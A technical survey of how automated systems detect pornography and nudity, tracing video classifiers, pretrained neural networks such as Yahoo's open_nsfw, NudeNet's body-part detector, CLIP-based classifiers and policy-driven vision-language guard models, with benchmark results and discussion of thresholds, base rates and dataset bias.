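The simplest way to classify a video is to pick some frames, classify each one as a picture and take a majority vote. Caetano, Avila and colleagues, in *Pornography Detection Using BossaNova Video Descriptor* (2014), pointed out that this fails when most of a pornographic video is not explicit. If two of its twenty shots show sex and the rest show dialogue, the vote is 18 to 2 for "harmless". A vote also counts a frame that barely crosses the threshold the same as one that is obviously pornographic.

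Caetano and colleagues instead combined the frames before classifying. They took the median of each number in the frames' descriptions over the whole video, then classified the resulting list. This raised accuracy by up to 2.8 percentage points over voting. It doesn't fully solve the problem, because a small minority of unusual frames, such as two explicit shots in twenty, would hardly change the median.

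Jansohn and colleagues also used movement as a clue. Compressed video already stores how blocks of pixels shift between frames, so a program can read the motion directly. The researchers expected sex scenes to show a regular rhythm and looked for one in the average motion of the whole frame. This worked badly, with an equal error rate of 37.9%, or 28.3% when they searched in three-second windows. Some pornographic clips had no repetitive motion, and some harmless ones, such as music videos with dancing, had a lot of it.

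A cruder measure, which counted how often motion of each direction and strength occurred in each of 12 blocks of the frame, worked better. It had an equal error rate of 12.5% using motion alone. Adding it to visual words reduced the error from 9.9% to 6.0%, so combining the two methods corrected some of the mistakes each made alone. The test used 932 clips from pornographic websites and 2,663 from YouTube.

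### Two shared collections

*BOSSA* (Avila, Thome and colleagues, 2011) introduced a video collection that others could request, so groups no longer had to test only on their own pictures. The collection, which Valle and colleagues also used, has 400 pornographic and 400 other videos and lasts nearly 80 hours. Researchers often call it NPDI, after the laboratory at the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil where some of Avila's team worked. The non-pornographic videos came from general video sites. Half were chosen at random, and half came from searches for words such as "beach", "wrestling" and "swimming", because such scenes had fooled skin detectors.

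The basic visual-word method classified 83% of the NPDI videos correctly. It counts a patch that barely falls into a word's group as much as a perfect match. Avila and colleagues kept more information by recording how far the patches lay from each word, and reached 87%. Caetano and colleagues reached 90.9% with their medians and a different description of the patches.

In *Pornography Classification* (2016), Moreira, Avila and colleagues enlarged the collection to 1,000 pornographic and 1,000 other videos, about 140 hours in all, and named it Pornography-2k. They took pornography from specialised sites and from YouTube, Vimeo and Vine, where they found it "surprisingly easy" to come across. The new collection includes cartoons and amateur videos. They split the videos at random into halves, trained on one half and tested on the other, swapped the halves, and repeated this five times. They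 also tested four ready-made programs.

| Detector, tested on Pornography-2k | Detection rate | False positive rate | Average of the two classes' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snitch Plus (skin) | 41.9% | 8.7% | 66.6% |
| MediaDetective (skin) | 63.3% | 19.6% | 71.9% |
| NuDetective (skin) | 59.7% | 14.5% | 72.6% |
| PornSeer Pro (body parts) | 74.1% | 15.9% | 79.1% |
| Visual words, vote over frames | 94.4% | 17.5% | 88.5% |
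| Visual words, combined over the whole video | 91.3% | 8.1% | 91.6% |
| Visual words that follow moving points | 95.5% | 4.0% | 95.8% |

The table makes the gap between the ready-made programs and the rest look larger than it is. The visual-word detectors, which used a refined form of the counts, were trained on half of the collection and tested on the other half, while the programs had not been trained on any of it. Jansohn and colleagues' comparison is fairer because both of their detectors were trained on the same clips, and there too visual words had about half the error of skin detection.

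Perez and colleagues then replaced visual words with a neural network, which learns its own patterns in many layers instead of sorting patches into fixed groups. They reached 97.9% on NPDI and 96.4% on Pornography-2k, the highest scores in their comparisons. Motion helped less than it had in 2009, since the network scored 96.0% on Pornography-2k from still frames alone and adding motion removed only about a tenth of the errors.

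### The collection as definition

These detectors also changed the target from nudity to pornography. Moreira and colleagues argued that nudity is a poor model of pornography, because swimmers show a lot of skin, while pornographic cartoons have no real skin and some fetish videos show people almost fully dressed. They used the same definition of pornography as Valle and colleagues, which depends on whether the material is meant to arouse. But a classifier learns only from two sets of training videos, and in NPDI one set came largely from pornographic sites and the other from general sites. It therefore learns to find whatever resembles the pornography its builders collected.

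Jones and Rehg's detector had also learned from labelled pictures, but it mostly measured skin, which limited what it could learn. Visual words are not specific to any subject. Ries, Romberg and Lienhart tested this in *Towards Universal Visual Vocabularies* (2010) while developing an adult filter. They built vocabularies from four sets of pictures: ordinary Flickr photographs, Flickr photographs mixed with bikini pictures, Flickr photographs mixed with adult pictures, and a standard collection of 101 kinds of object. All four worked about equally well for recognising adult pictures, so visual words learned from photographs of baseball and flowers can be used to describe pornography. Perez and colleagues similarly trained their neural network only on a general collection of plants, animals and objects, and used pornography only to train the final classifier. It still scored 94.6% on Pornography-2k.

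The labelled examples therefore determine whether such a program detects pornography or something else. In *Recognition of Critical Visual Content*, Opitz and Beleznai (2012) used one framework to detect both adult content and swastikas, and Moreira and colleagues cite a similar detector for child abuse images.

The drawback of this flexibility is that a classifier will use any difference between the two sets of examples, whether or not it has to do with sex. Pornographic sites often put their logos on videos, so Moreira and colleagues cut off the outer tenth of each frame in one of their tests. This made no significant difference to the error rate, which suggests that logos weren't a problem, but the test didn't check for differences in lighting, camera quality or furniture. The pornographic videos were also longer, averaging about six minutes, compared with about two and a half for the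 others.

If clips from a single filming session appear in both the training and test sets, a detector can also score well by recognising the room. Jansohn and colleagues put all clips from a session in the same set. The random split of Pornography-2k balanced only the numbers of pornographic and other videos.

### From a balanced test to live traffic

A score of 95% or more on these collections is good evidence that one method beats another on the same videos, but weak evidence about how many errors a site would see. For example, at the error rates in the last row of the table, only about 19% of flagged uploads would be pornographic on a site where 1% of all uploads are.

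The collections are also too small to measure the low false positive rates that a large site needs. If a detector wrongly flagged none of NPDI's 400 harmless videos, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.75% (at 95% confidence), which would mean 7,500 false alarms per million harmless uploads. Small differences between methods are uncertain for the same reason. Perez and colleagues' improvement from 97.0% to 97.9% on NPDI amounts to about seven videos out of 800.

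The harmless videos aren't a sample of ordinary uploads either. Because the collectors searched for beaches and wrestling, these scenes are probably more common in the test than on a video site, which would make the test harder than real traffic. But it contains only the difficult subjects that the collectors thought of or happened to draw. Caetano and colleagues found that their detector wrongly flagged breastfeeding, children being bathed and beach scenes. It missed pornographic videos of poor quality and borderline ones with few explicit elements. These errors would therefore be more common on a site with many family videos or webcam uploads than the average score suggests.

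Lienhart and Hauke thought objectionable pictures were too diverse for anyone to assume that a sample of them is complete and representative. Partly for this reason, their filter classifies a picture by comparing it with similar labelled examples. When the filter makes a mistake, the operator can add the picture to the labelled set, and the filter uses it from then on without retraining.

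## Nudity as a score or a list of body parts

From about 2015, researchers built nudity detectors from neural networks already trained to recognise everyday objects. Most of these detectors give a whole picture a single score, or a few scores for classes such as "porn" and "sexy". NudeNet, a widely used exception, marks and names the body parts in a picture, and its user decides which of them count as nudity.

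### Retraining a network on pornography

Most detectors of this period were convolutional neural networks, which process a picture in layers. The first layer slides small filters over the pixels, and each filter responds to a simple pattern such as an edge or a spot of colour. The second layer applies filters to those responses to detect combinations such as corners. Later layers respond to larger, more specific patterns, and the last layer turns their responses into a score for each class. Training adjusts the numbers in all the layers.

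These networks have far more adjustable numbers than nudity researchers have pictures. Moustafa (2015), in *Applying deep learning to classify pornographic images and videos*, used AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet contest in object recognition. His version has almost 56 million adjustable numbers, while the NPDI videos supply only 16,727 key frames. He therefore started from a copy of AlexNet already trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. He replaced the last of its eight layers with a new one that had two outputs, "benign" and "porn", and trained only that layer on the NPDI frames. Reusing what a network has learned from one task to do another is called transfer learning. He did the same with GoogLeNet, a newer network with 22 layers.

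Moustafa also trained both networks from scratch for comparison. He set each network to miss 10% of the pornographic frames and counted how many harmless frames it wrongly flagged. Retraining only the last layer of the pretrained networks gave a false positive rate of 13% for AlexNet and 9% for the newer GoogLeNet, compared with 32% and 20% when he trained them from scratch.

To classify whole videos, Moustafa took a majority vote over the frames. His best version ran both networks on every frame and used the larger of their two scores. It classified 94.1% of the videos correctly, compared with 90.9% for Caetano and colleagues' visual words. The results varied by two or three percentage points between the five splits of the collection, which is too much to tell which of his networks is best. But they do show that a general-purpose network with one new layer could at least match a method specialists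 had refined for years.

### Yahoo's open_nsfw

Yahoo built open_nsfw using transfer learning and released it for free in September 2016. Its engineers, Mahadeokar and Pesavento, said they knew of no other open-source model for the task (The Register, 2016). In a blog post, they limited the model to pornographic images and excluded sketches, cartoons, text and violence.

Mahadeokar and Pesavento took several network designs already trained on ImageNet and replaced the last layer of each, which had 1,000 outputs, with one that had two. Unlike Moustafa, they then trained the whole network further, on pictures that Yahoo's editors had labelled, and let the new layer change five times as fast as the others. The designs that did better on ImageNet also did better on NSFW pictures. The pair released a slimmed-down version of a 50-layer ResNet because it offered a good compromise between accuracy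 and speed. It takes less than half a second per picture on an ordinary processor. According to Wolfram's *Yahoo Open NSFW Model V1*, it has 5.9 million parameters, about a tenth as many as Moustafa's AlexNet.

The network's last layer produces two numbers, *a* for NSFW and *b* for safe, and a formula called softmax turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

score = e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*).

If the two numbers are equal, the score is 0.5. If *a* is larger by 2, the score is 0.88. Yahoo advised developers to treat a picture that scores below 0.2 as probably safe and one above 0.8 as very probably NSFW. Pictures in between could be sorted into levels. Yahoo also recommended that developers collect test pictures that fit their own definition, use an ROC curve to choose a threshold, and have people check borderline cases.

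The chance that a picture with a score of 0.8 is pornographic may not be 80%, because that chance, like precision, depends on how common pornography is on the site. Suppose Yahoo had trained the network on equal numbers of NSFW and safe pictures, and 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, was right for that mixture. On a site where one picture in a hundred is pornographic, the odds for the same score would be 4 to 99, a chance of about 4%. Users can't make this correction because Yahoo didn't publish the training images or their proportions, so they have to measure the error rates on their own pictures.

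*PEDA 376K*, which presents a labelled collection of pornographic pictures, criticises detection services for returning probabilities, leaving the final decision to users, and not sharing their training data. The complaint about data is hard to rebut, but a fixed verdict would suit only users who shared the developer's definition of NSFW.

Because the training pictures were secret, outsiders had to work out Yahoo's definition from the network itself. Gabriel Goh, then a doctoral student, did this in October 2016, according to Active Archives' *NSFW "dreams"* (2016). In *Image Synthesis from Yahoo's open_nsfw*, Goh used a second network that generates natural-looking pictures and adjusted its input step by step until open_nsfw gave its pictures the highest possible score. The resulting pictures were clearly pornographic.

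Goh then searched for pictures with the lowest possible score, and the search produced hills, streams and other scenery. Goh thought that Yahoo's safe training pictures had probably included many landscapes, so the "safe" output responded to scenery as well as to the absence of pornography. If so, a pornographic picture taken in a meadow could score lower than one taken in a bedroom. Goh considered treating scenery as a sign of safety a fair rule of thumb, since most pornography isn't set in such places.

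Goh's last experiment combined open_nsfw with a network that recognises places to generate pictures that looked like a canyon or a tower but scored close to 1. Goh also made innocent versions of each place. The five beaches scored at most 0.04, but three of the five deserts scored between 0.5 and 0.9. Forsyth and Fleck's program had also misclassified deserts. Goh published only favourite results, so they show that the network can make such mistakes but not how often.

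Yahoo no longer maintains open_nsfw, but other programmers have rewritten it for newer software. *Open-NSFW 2*, the version that Riccio and colleagues tested on art, describes the original as a "favourite choice".

### The "sexy" class

Gant Laborde, a programmer, trained a network with five classes: neutral pictures, harmless drawings, pornographic drawings ("hentai"), "porn" and "sexy". The two classes for drawings covered material that Yahoo had left out. Laborde used scripts that downloaded pictures from hundreds of Reddit forums and labelled each picture according to its forum. The definition of "sexy" therefore came from what users posted in certain Reddit forums and what the moderators did not remove.

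Laborde started with Inception v3, another network trained on ImageNet, and replaced its last layer with three new ones, which gave an accuracy of 87%. Retraining some of the older layers as well raised it to 91%. The 300,000 pictures were too many to check for wrong labels, but Laborde could check the ones that the network got wrong, about 5,400 in each class. Laborde put a demonstration online, where users noticed that the network was too sensitive to pictures of women and kept misclassifying the actor Jeff Goldblum. After more training on new pictures, the accuracy reached 93%.

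The "sexy" class covers pictures between neutral and pornographic, such as a person in a bikini, so a school can block them while a dating app allows them. But the five scores always add up to 1, so a picture on the border between two classes has its score split between them. In one sample result from the model's documentation, a picture scores 0.52 for "sexy", 0.44 for "porn" and 0.02 for "neutral". *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (2025), in its tests of such classifiers, counts a picture as unsafe only if a single NSFW class scores above 0.7, so this picture would pass as safe. A user who applied the same threshold to the sum of the "sexy" and "porn" scores, 0.96, would block it.

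Akyon and Temizel found that the meaning of "sexy" also differs between the LSPD and NudeNet datasets. They add that a single "sexy" class is too coarse for real decisions, because cleavage may be acceptable where lingerie is not.

Developers have since replaced the class with finer ones. Freepik, an image company, uses four levels: neutral, low, medium and high. According to *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), the company tuned its detector on 100,000 pictures with synthetic labels. Sightengine's commercial service, described in its *Nudity Detection* documentation, grades how revealing a male chest is and reports whether the setting is a pool, lake or sea, elsewhere outdoors, or indoors, so a customer can allow a bare chest at a pool and block it in a bedroom. Hive's *Visual Moderation* describes separate classes for swimwear, underwear and shirtless people, but says many customers don't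 moderate on them individually.

Finer levels suit the pictures better, but someone still has to decide where one level ends and the next begins. *MONET* (2026), which presents a large open collection for training image generators, arranged its pictures by the scores of Bumble's detector and of another built by the company Jasper. With both detectors, the pictures changed gradually from clearly safe to explicit, and there was no gap in the scores where a threshold would naturally fall.

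### NudeNet's list of parts

The programmer Bedapudi Praneeth released NudeNet in 2019. It contains an object detector, a program that draws a rectangle (a "box") around each thing it finds in a picture and labels it. The detector scores many candidate boxes for every category it can recognize, then discards those with low scores and those that overlap a higher-scoring box of the same category.

The first version of *NudeNet* combined a classifier that labeled whole pictures "nude" or "safe" with a detector for exposed parts such as bellies, buttocks and female breasts. The second version added parts that were "provocative, but covered". The current version, from the group notAI-tech, has 18 labels. They include covered and exposed versions of the belly, buttocks, anus, feet, armpits, female breast and female genitalia, but only exposed versions of the male chest and male genitalia. The other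 two labels are for male and female faces.

Drawing boxes by hand is slow. Volunteers labelled 12,000 pictures for the first detector, according to notAI-tech. For the second, the developers used software to label 160,000 pictures, partly from heat maps, which show the areas of a picture that most influenced a classifier's output. The detector could therefore repeat the classifier's mistakes. At least some of the pictures came from NudeNet's classifier collection, in which investigators later found images of child sexual abuse.

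The output is a list, so the user has to supply a rule for classifying the picture. *SHIFT* (2026), a study of how to steer image generators, counts a picture as inappropriate if NudeNet finds any of nine exposed parts with a score above 0.6. The nine include feet, armpits and bellies, so a picture of a clothed man in sandals could qualify. *FS-LSPD* (Phan, Che and Vu, 2026), by the researchers who made LSPD, labels pictures only for breasts, male genitals, female genitals and the anus, and treats a picture with none of these as harmless. It allows several labels per picture and drops the "sexy" class.

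A program can also learn the rule for classifying a picture from its detected body parts. *A Novel Pornographic Visual Content Classifier*, an earlier paper by the LSPD researchers, feeds the detected parts, along with information about skin and the presence of people, into a support vector machine that classifies the picture as pornographic or not.

With a list of body parts, police can see why a picture was classed as pornographic without having to look at it. *Private Body Part Detection using Deep Learning* (Tabone, Bonnici and colleagues, 2020) describes a system built for this purpose. One network first decided whether a picture was pornographic. If it was, the system cut the picture into squares of 128 by 128 pixels, and a second network sorted the squares into seven classes: four kinds of body part, with female genitalia split into posing and sexual activity, plus sex toys and everything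 else. The first network classified about 95% of 100 test pictures correctly. The whole system labelled only 62% of the squares correctly, compared with about 14% for guessing. It mistook large patches of bare skin for private parts and had trouble with parts that weren't centred in a square.

NudeNet draws a box wherever it finds a part, which avoids the problem of fixed squares, but it makes other errors. *VisualErase* (2026), another study of image generators, found no recognisable explicit anatomy in 118 generated pictures, but NudeNet flagged 36 of them. The false alarms came from male torsos, clothed people, blurred areas, armour and puppets. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) found that NudeNet both missed parts and reported false ones, even in pictures chosen for their obvious nudity.

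### One picture, two kinds of detector

notAI-tech publishes NudeNet's result for a sample picture of a naked woman. The table shows which parts remain on the list at three thresholds.

| Part | Score | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed belly | 0.851 | kept | kept | kept |
| Female face | 0.803 | kept | kept | kept |
| Exposed female breast | 0.796 | kept | kept | dropped |
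| Exposed female breast | 0.771 | kept | kept | dropped |
| Exposed armpit | 0.701 | kept | kept | dropped |
| Exposed female genitalia | 0.680 | kept | dropped | dropped |

Suppose a whole-image detector gives the same picture a score of 0.95. A moderator can tell from the score that the picture resembles the pornography in the training set, but not what in the picture caused the score. NudeNet lists the body parts and their positions. The box for the genitalia, for example, is 14 pixels wide and 24 high. A program can use these positions to cover the parts and publish the rest of the picture, and NudeNet includes a function that covers them.

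The list depends heavily on the threshold. A rule against exposed breasts and genitals would block the picture at 0.6 or 0.7 but allow it at 0.8, where only the belly and face remain on the list. Researchers have used very different thresholds with NudeNet. *VisualErase* reports results at 0.45, *SafeVision* uses 0.5, and *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8 because lower settings produce many false alarms.

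If the woman puts on a bikini, a parts detector that works correctly changes "exposed" to "covered" for her breasts and genitals, and the rule allows the picture. The whole-image score might fall only to 0.6, because the pose and the amount of skin are nearly the same, so the list of parts is more useful for a rule about nudity. But if the picture shows a couple having sex under a sheet, the parts detector may find only two faces and some feet. The whole-image detector may recognise the scene from similar pornography in its training data, which makes its score more useful for a rule about pornography.

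### Embeddings

In Moustafa's network, the seven fixed layers turn each frame into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the last layer takes only that list as input. A good network gives similar pictures similar embeddings. Once the embeddings exist, training a new classifier on them takes little time or computation.

Many recent detectors use embeddings from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP turns a picture and a sentence into lists of the same length, and places a picture close to the sentences that describe it. The usual measure of closeness between two lists **u** and **v** is their cosine similarity:

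cos(**u**, **v**) = Σ *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ / (√Σ *u*ᵢ² × √Σ *v*ᵢ²).

Some detectors compare a picture's embedding, which is a list of numbers, with the embeddings of phrases, so a developer can build one without any nude pictures. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* describes a detector that compares a picture with 17 phrases for NSFW concepts. Stable Diffusion's safety checker also makes such comparisons.

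LAION instead trained a classifier, *CLIP based NSFW Detector* (2022), on CLIP embeddings of labelled pictures. It takes the 768 numbers that one version of CLIP produces for a picture and returns a score between 0 and 1. In NVIDIA's version, *nemo_curator.models.nsfw*, successive layers turn the 768 numbers into 64, 512, 256 and finally one. This version has about 214,000 adjustable numbers, roughly a twenty-eighth as many as open_nsfw. A small classifier was useful to LAION, whose largest collection contains 5.85 billion captioned pictures. Most of the computation goes into the embeddings, which also serve other purposes, such as searching the collection.

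LAION published the embeddings it had used for training, but warned that they were unsuitable for testing because people had not checked all the labels. It also supplied a hand-labelled test set. The detector is still in use, and NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier* offers it as a filter for people who prepare training data. The detector's main limitation comes from CLIP. If CLIP gives a bikini picture and a topless picture nearly the same embedding, a classifier that uses only the embedding can't tell them apart, however many examples it trains on.

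### The 2023 comparison

Akyon and Temizel trained six networks on three collections and tested them alongside two ready-made safety checkers. The largest collection, LSPD (2022), contains 500,000 pictures and 4,000 videos, and its picture labels are porn, normal, sexy, hentai and drawings. NudeNet's collection has the labels safe, sexy and nude, and an older one, AdultContent, has only safe and adult.

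They scored the detectors by F1, which combines precision and detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate).

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. For a collection with several labels, Akyon and Temizel computed F1 for each label and averaged the results.

| Detector | LSPD | NudeNet collection | AdultContent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, trained on the same collection | 0.952 | 0.886 | 0.991 |
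| ConvNeXt, trained on LSPD | 0.952 | 0.893 | 0.984 |
| MobileNetV3 (small), trained on the same collection | 0.934 | 0.857 | 0.987 |
| Vision transformer, trained on the same collection | 0.920 | 0.839 | 0.978 |
| LAION's safety checker | 0.791 | 0.882 | 0.974 |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | not tested | not tested | 0.939 |

ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network, and MobileNetV3 is a small one designed for phones. The LAION checker in the table has five classes and is a different program from the embedding classifier described above.

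Because the networks differed so little, Akyon and Temizel concluded that performance was "saturated". They asked for more varied and harder test pictures. "Sexy" had the lowest score of any class for every network trained on LSPD. In the middle column, ConvNeXt did slightly better on NudeNet's collection after training on LSPD than after training on NudeNet's own pictures, even though the two collections define "sexy" differently. Since training on NudeNet's own pictures gave no advantage, many of the remaining errors probably come from inconsistent labels.

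Akyon and Temizel also concluded that convolutional networks suit the task better than vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and learn which patches to relate to each other. This conclusion is weaker because they trained every network for only six passes through the data and noted that the transformer was slow to learn. With longer training, the transformer might have caught up.

### Tests with harder pictures

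Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) built a more difficult test, *UnsafeBench*, and published it at a security conference in 2025. They searched LAION's 5.85 billion pictures and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures, for 158 keywords associated with unsafe content. Three of the researchers then labelled the results, which left 10,146 pictures in 11 categories. Because every picture matched an unsafe keyword, even the safe ones tend to resemble unsafe ones. The labellers' agreement across all categories was only 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

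The detectors' average F1 for sexual pictures was close to 0.8, well below most of the scores in the 2023 comparison. NudeNet and LAION's embedding classifier, which were both trained on real photographs, did worse on AI-generated pictures. Artistic styles and grids of several pictures in one frame also confused them. NudeNet's classifier was also trained without any pretrained layers, and detectors trained this way were the easiest to fool with small, deliberate changes to the pixels. Transfer learning may therefore make detectors harder to fool as well as more accurate.

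A company that sells a child-safety filter tested it against four public detectors on the 1,054 pictures in the sexual category, 683 of which were unsafe. Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the conflict of interest in *KidsNanny*. The false positive rates in the table are calculated from the precision and detection rates they report. The last row shows the scores of a program that flags every picture.

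| Detector | Detection rate | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falconsai | 40.7% | 7% | 0.56 |
| Adam-ViT | 67.8% | 29% | 0.74 |
| Freepik | 76.1% | 21% | 0.81 |
| NudeNet | 78.2% | 51% | 0.76 |
| KidsNanny, pictures only | 89.0% | 36% | 0.85 |
| Flagging every picture | 100% | 100% | 0.79 |

Three of the four public detectors have a lower F1 than a program that flags everything, partly because frequent flagging tends to raise F1 when nearly two thirds of the pictures are unsafe. The false positive rates are more informative. NudeNet flagged about half of the safe pictures here, but all the detectors were right about 99% of the time on 11,685 pictures without people. As with the earlier detectors, the false positive rate depends on which harmless pictures the testers used. Freepik's detector, a vision transformer, was the most accurate of the four public ones, which is further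 evidence against the 2023 conclusion about transformers.

Falconsai's detector, another vision transformer, looks permissive in the table because it missed more than half of the unsafe pictures. *MONET* seems to contradict this. It reports running a detector it calls Falcon, probably the same one, on its collection and finding that many of the rejected pictures were only mildly unsafe or not clearly unsafe.

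The two findings are compatible if unsafe pictures are rare in *MONET*'s collection. At the error rates in the table, if 1% of pictures were unsafe, Falconsai would miss most of them, and only about 5% of the pictures it flagged would be unsafe.

*Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) compared NudeNet and three other methods with human labels. Some disagreements came from how much nudity or violence each detector tolerated. The study chose a model that answers questions about pictures, because it was accurate and changing the question changed what it looked for. In a later version of the study, *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), the program asks the model whether a picture shows a given kind of content, takes the probability of a "Yes" answer as the score,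 and flags the picture if the score is above 0.5.

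## Nudity as whatever a written policy says

A vision-language model takes in pictures and text and replies in text, so developers can give it a written policy defining forbidden content and ask whether a picture breaks it. Changing the definition in an older detector usually means relabelling pictures and retraining it, but with a vision-language model developers only have to edit the policy. In principle, a clinic, a museum and a school could share one model and each write its own rules.

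### One check, step by step

*ShieldGemma 2* (ShieldGemma Team, 2025) describes a detector of the same name that Google built from Gemma 3, a general vision-language model. The user sends the detector a picture, then an instruction to apply only the specific wording of the policy, then the policy itself. The default policy on sexual content forbids "explicit or graphic sexual acts" and gives pornography, erotic nudity and sexual assault as examples. The prompt ends with a question about whether the image violates the policy and an instruction to begin the answer with "Yes" or "No".

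A language model gives every possible next word a probability. The program takes the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" and combines them into a score:

score = (*y* + α) / (*y* + *n* + 2α),

where *y* and *n* are the two probabilities, each raised to the power 1/*T*. Raising either of the settings *T* and α pulls the score towards 0.5. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2. With *T* = 1 and α = 0 the score is 0.75, and with α = 0.1 it is 0.70. The user then compares the score with a threshold, as with an older detector.

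Some models also explain their verdicts. In *LlavaGuard*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) trained a model to return a rating, a category and a short explanation. One example in their training data rates a picture of people playing chess in a pool as safe because, although the players are shirtless, no genitals are visible.

Such explanations help a moderator check a verdict against the policy, but they are weak evidence of how the model reached it. LlavaGuard generates its explanation after its rating. Helff and colleagues also produced many of the training explanations by asking another model to justify verdicts that people had chosen. Human reviewers agreed with 88% of LlavaGuard's ratings and 81% of its explanations.

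### Policies and training data

LlavaGuard's default policy has nine categories, each with a list of what a picture "should not" contain and a list of what it "can" contain. Under sexual content, it forbids "sexually explicit (i.e., erotic) content" and allows sex education and affectionate couples. Under nudity, it forbids visible genitalia, which it defines to include breasts and nipples, and allows artistic nudity only if none of these are visible. Users can move items from one list to the other or permit a whole category. A museum, for example, would have to change the nudity rule to show many of its paintings.

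Helff and colleagues started from a picture database made for research on moral judgement. It had almost no sexual pictures, so they added some from Google and Bing searches. People labelled the pictures according to the default policy. To teach the model to follow edited policies, the researchers took pictures that broke a rule, edited the policy to permit that category, and changed the label to "safe". This gave them 5,466 examples.

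On 824 examples held back for testing, the larger LlavaGuard model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe pictures) of 90.8%. OpenAI's general model GPT-4o reached 72.9%. OpenAI's moderation service, whose categories customers cannot edit, reached 66.9%. Meta's Llama Guard 3 classified nearly every picture as safe and reached 50.3%. The test favours LlavaGuard, because the same people labelled its training pictures and the test pictures by the same standard.

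Google trained ShieldGemma 2 on about 10,000 generated pictures for each of its three policies (sexual content, violence and dangerous content) and 120,000 pictures from the web. Another Google model, Gemini 2 Flash, labelled them. In a test on about 500 generated pictures for the sexual policy, 39% of which broke it, ShieldGemma 2 detected 89.7% of the violations with 87.6% precision. These figures imply a false positive rate of about 8%, so if only 1% of pictures broke the policy, precision would be about 10%. GPT-4o mini detected 97.7% of the violations, but with only 68.3% precision.

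The newest of these systems is Shieldstral, which the French company Mistral AI released in August 2026. In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) reduce each policy to a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content contain NSFW or sexually explicit material?" They trained the model on 54.1 million examples, 4.5 million of them with pictures. Many examples pair the same content with two similar questions, one answered "yes" and the other "no", so the model has to use the question to answer correctly. It flags anything that scores above 0.5. Its average F1 on three picture tests was 0.838, compared with 0.776 for the next best model. According to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, the model runs on a single graphics processor with 16 GB of memory.

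Companies still build detectors for a single purpose as well. OpenAI (2026) published one for CSAM in November.

### UnsafeBench, on real and generated pictures

Qu and colleagues included three vision-language models in UnsafeBench, their test of real and AI-generated pictures. They asked each model about every picture three times, with different wording each time, and took a majority vote. The table gives F1 for the sexual category.

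| Detector | Real pictures | Generated pictures | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 | 0.624 |
| LAION's embedding classifier | 0.783 | 0.678 | 0.738 |
| MultiHeaded, trained on generated pictures | 0.692 | 0.815 | 0.757 |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 0.833 | 0.727 | 0.785 |
| InstructBLIP (vision-language) | 0.796 | 0.757 | 0.777 |
| LLaVA (vision-language) | 0.674 | 0.866 | 0.780 |
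| GPT-4V (vision-language) | 0.866 | 0.827 | 0.847 |

GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, was the best overall, but the two open vision-language models did no better than Stable Diffusion's much simpler checker. Their advantage in 2024 was that they could also judge categories such as fraud and self-harm, which most of the older classifiers don't cover.

Newer models have raised the top score only a little. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) report 0.890 on sexual pictures for their own model, SafeGuard-VL. ShieldGemma 2 scored 0.729, lower than the Stable Diffusion checker's score. In Calvi and colleagues' comparison, which didn't include SafeGuard-VL, Shieldstral had the highest score over all categories.

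UnsafeBench gives each picture one label, so a model can do well on it without using the policy. Google's team had to relabel the pictures by its own policies before testing ShieldGemma 2 on them, and many that Qu and colleagues had labeled unsafe became safe. With the new labels, ShieldGemma 2 scored 0.642 on sexual pictures and LlavaGuard scored 0.421.

### One picture under several policies

In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote policies for different kinds of organisation, each with an exact rule for what to block. The table shows how five of their nudity rules apply to three pictures.

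| Policy | Oil painting of a nude | Anatomy photograph showing genitals | Woman in a bikini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | allowed | blocked | allowed |
| Family | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Medical | blocked | allowed | allowed |
| Lingerie shop | blocked | blocked | allowed |
| Museum | allowed | blocked | blocked |

No single threshold on a nudity score could produce all five rows. The medical policy allows the photograph and blocks the painting, while the museum policy does the opposite, so a detector would have to recognise the kind of picture as well as how much nudity it shows. NudeNet's list of body parts isn't enough to tell the two pictures apart, because both may show the same parts.

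### Do the answers follow the policy?

Helff and colleagues tested whether LlavaGuard follows an edited policy. They declared the broken rule void and checked whether the verdict changed to "safe". Their score combined the share of correct answers on this test with balanced accuracy. LlavaGuard's larger model scored 89.9%, which implies it got about 89% of these examples right.

Llama Guard 3 had a combined score of 66.9%, higher than OpenAI's moderation service, although it found fewer than 1% of the unsafe pictures. The score is flawed because the correct answer after the policy edit is always "safe", so a model that calls everything safe gets all the edited examples right. LlavaGuard also caught 91% of the unsafe pictures, so it had learned to respond to this kind of edit. But the edit permits a whole category, which is a crude change, and LlavaGuard had seen many such changes in training.

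Piao and colleagues used policies that differ more from the usual ones. They took unsafe pictures from LlavaGuard's test set and used an image editor to replace the offending part, for example turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled about 60 pairs of original and edited pictures under five policies, ranging from one that allows everything to one that forbids even a kiss. A model that followed the most permissive policy would pass every picture, but LlavaGuard's larger model passed only 49% and ShieldGemma 2 only 45%.

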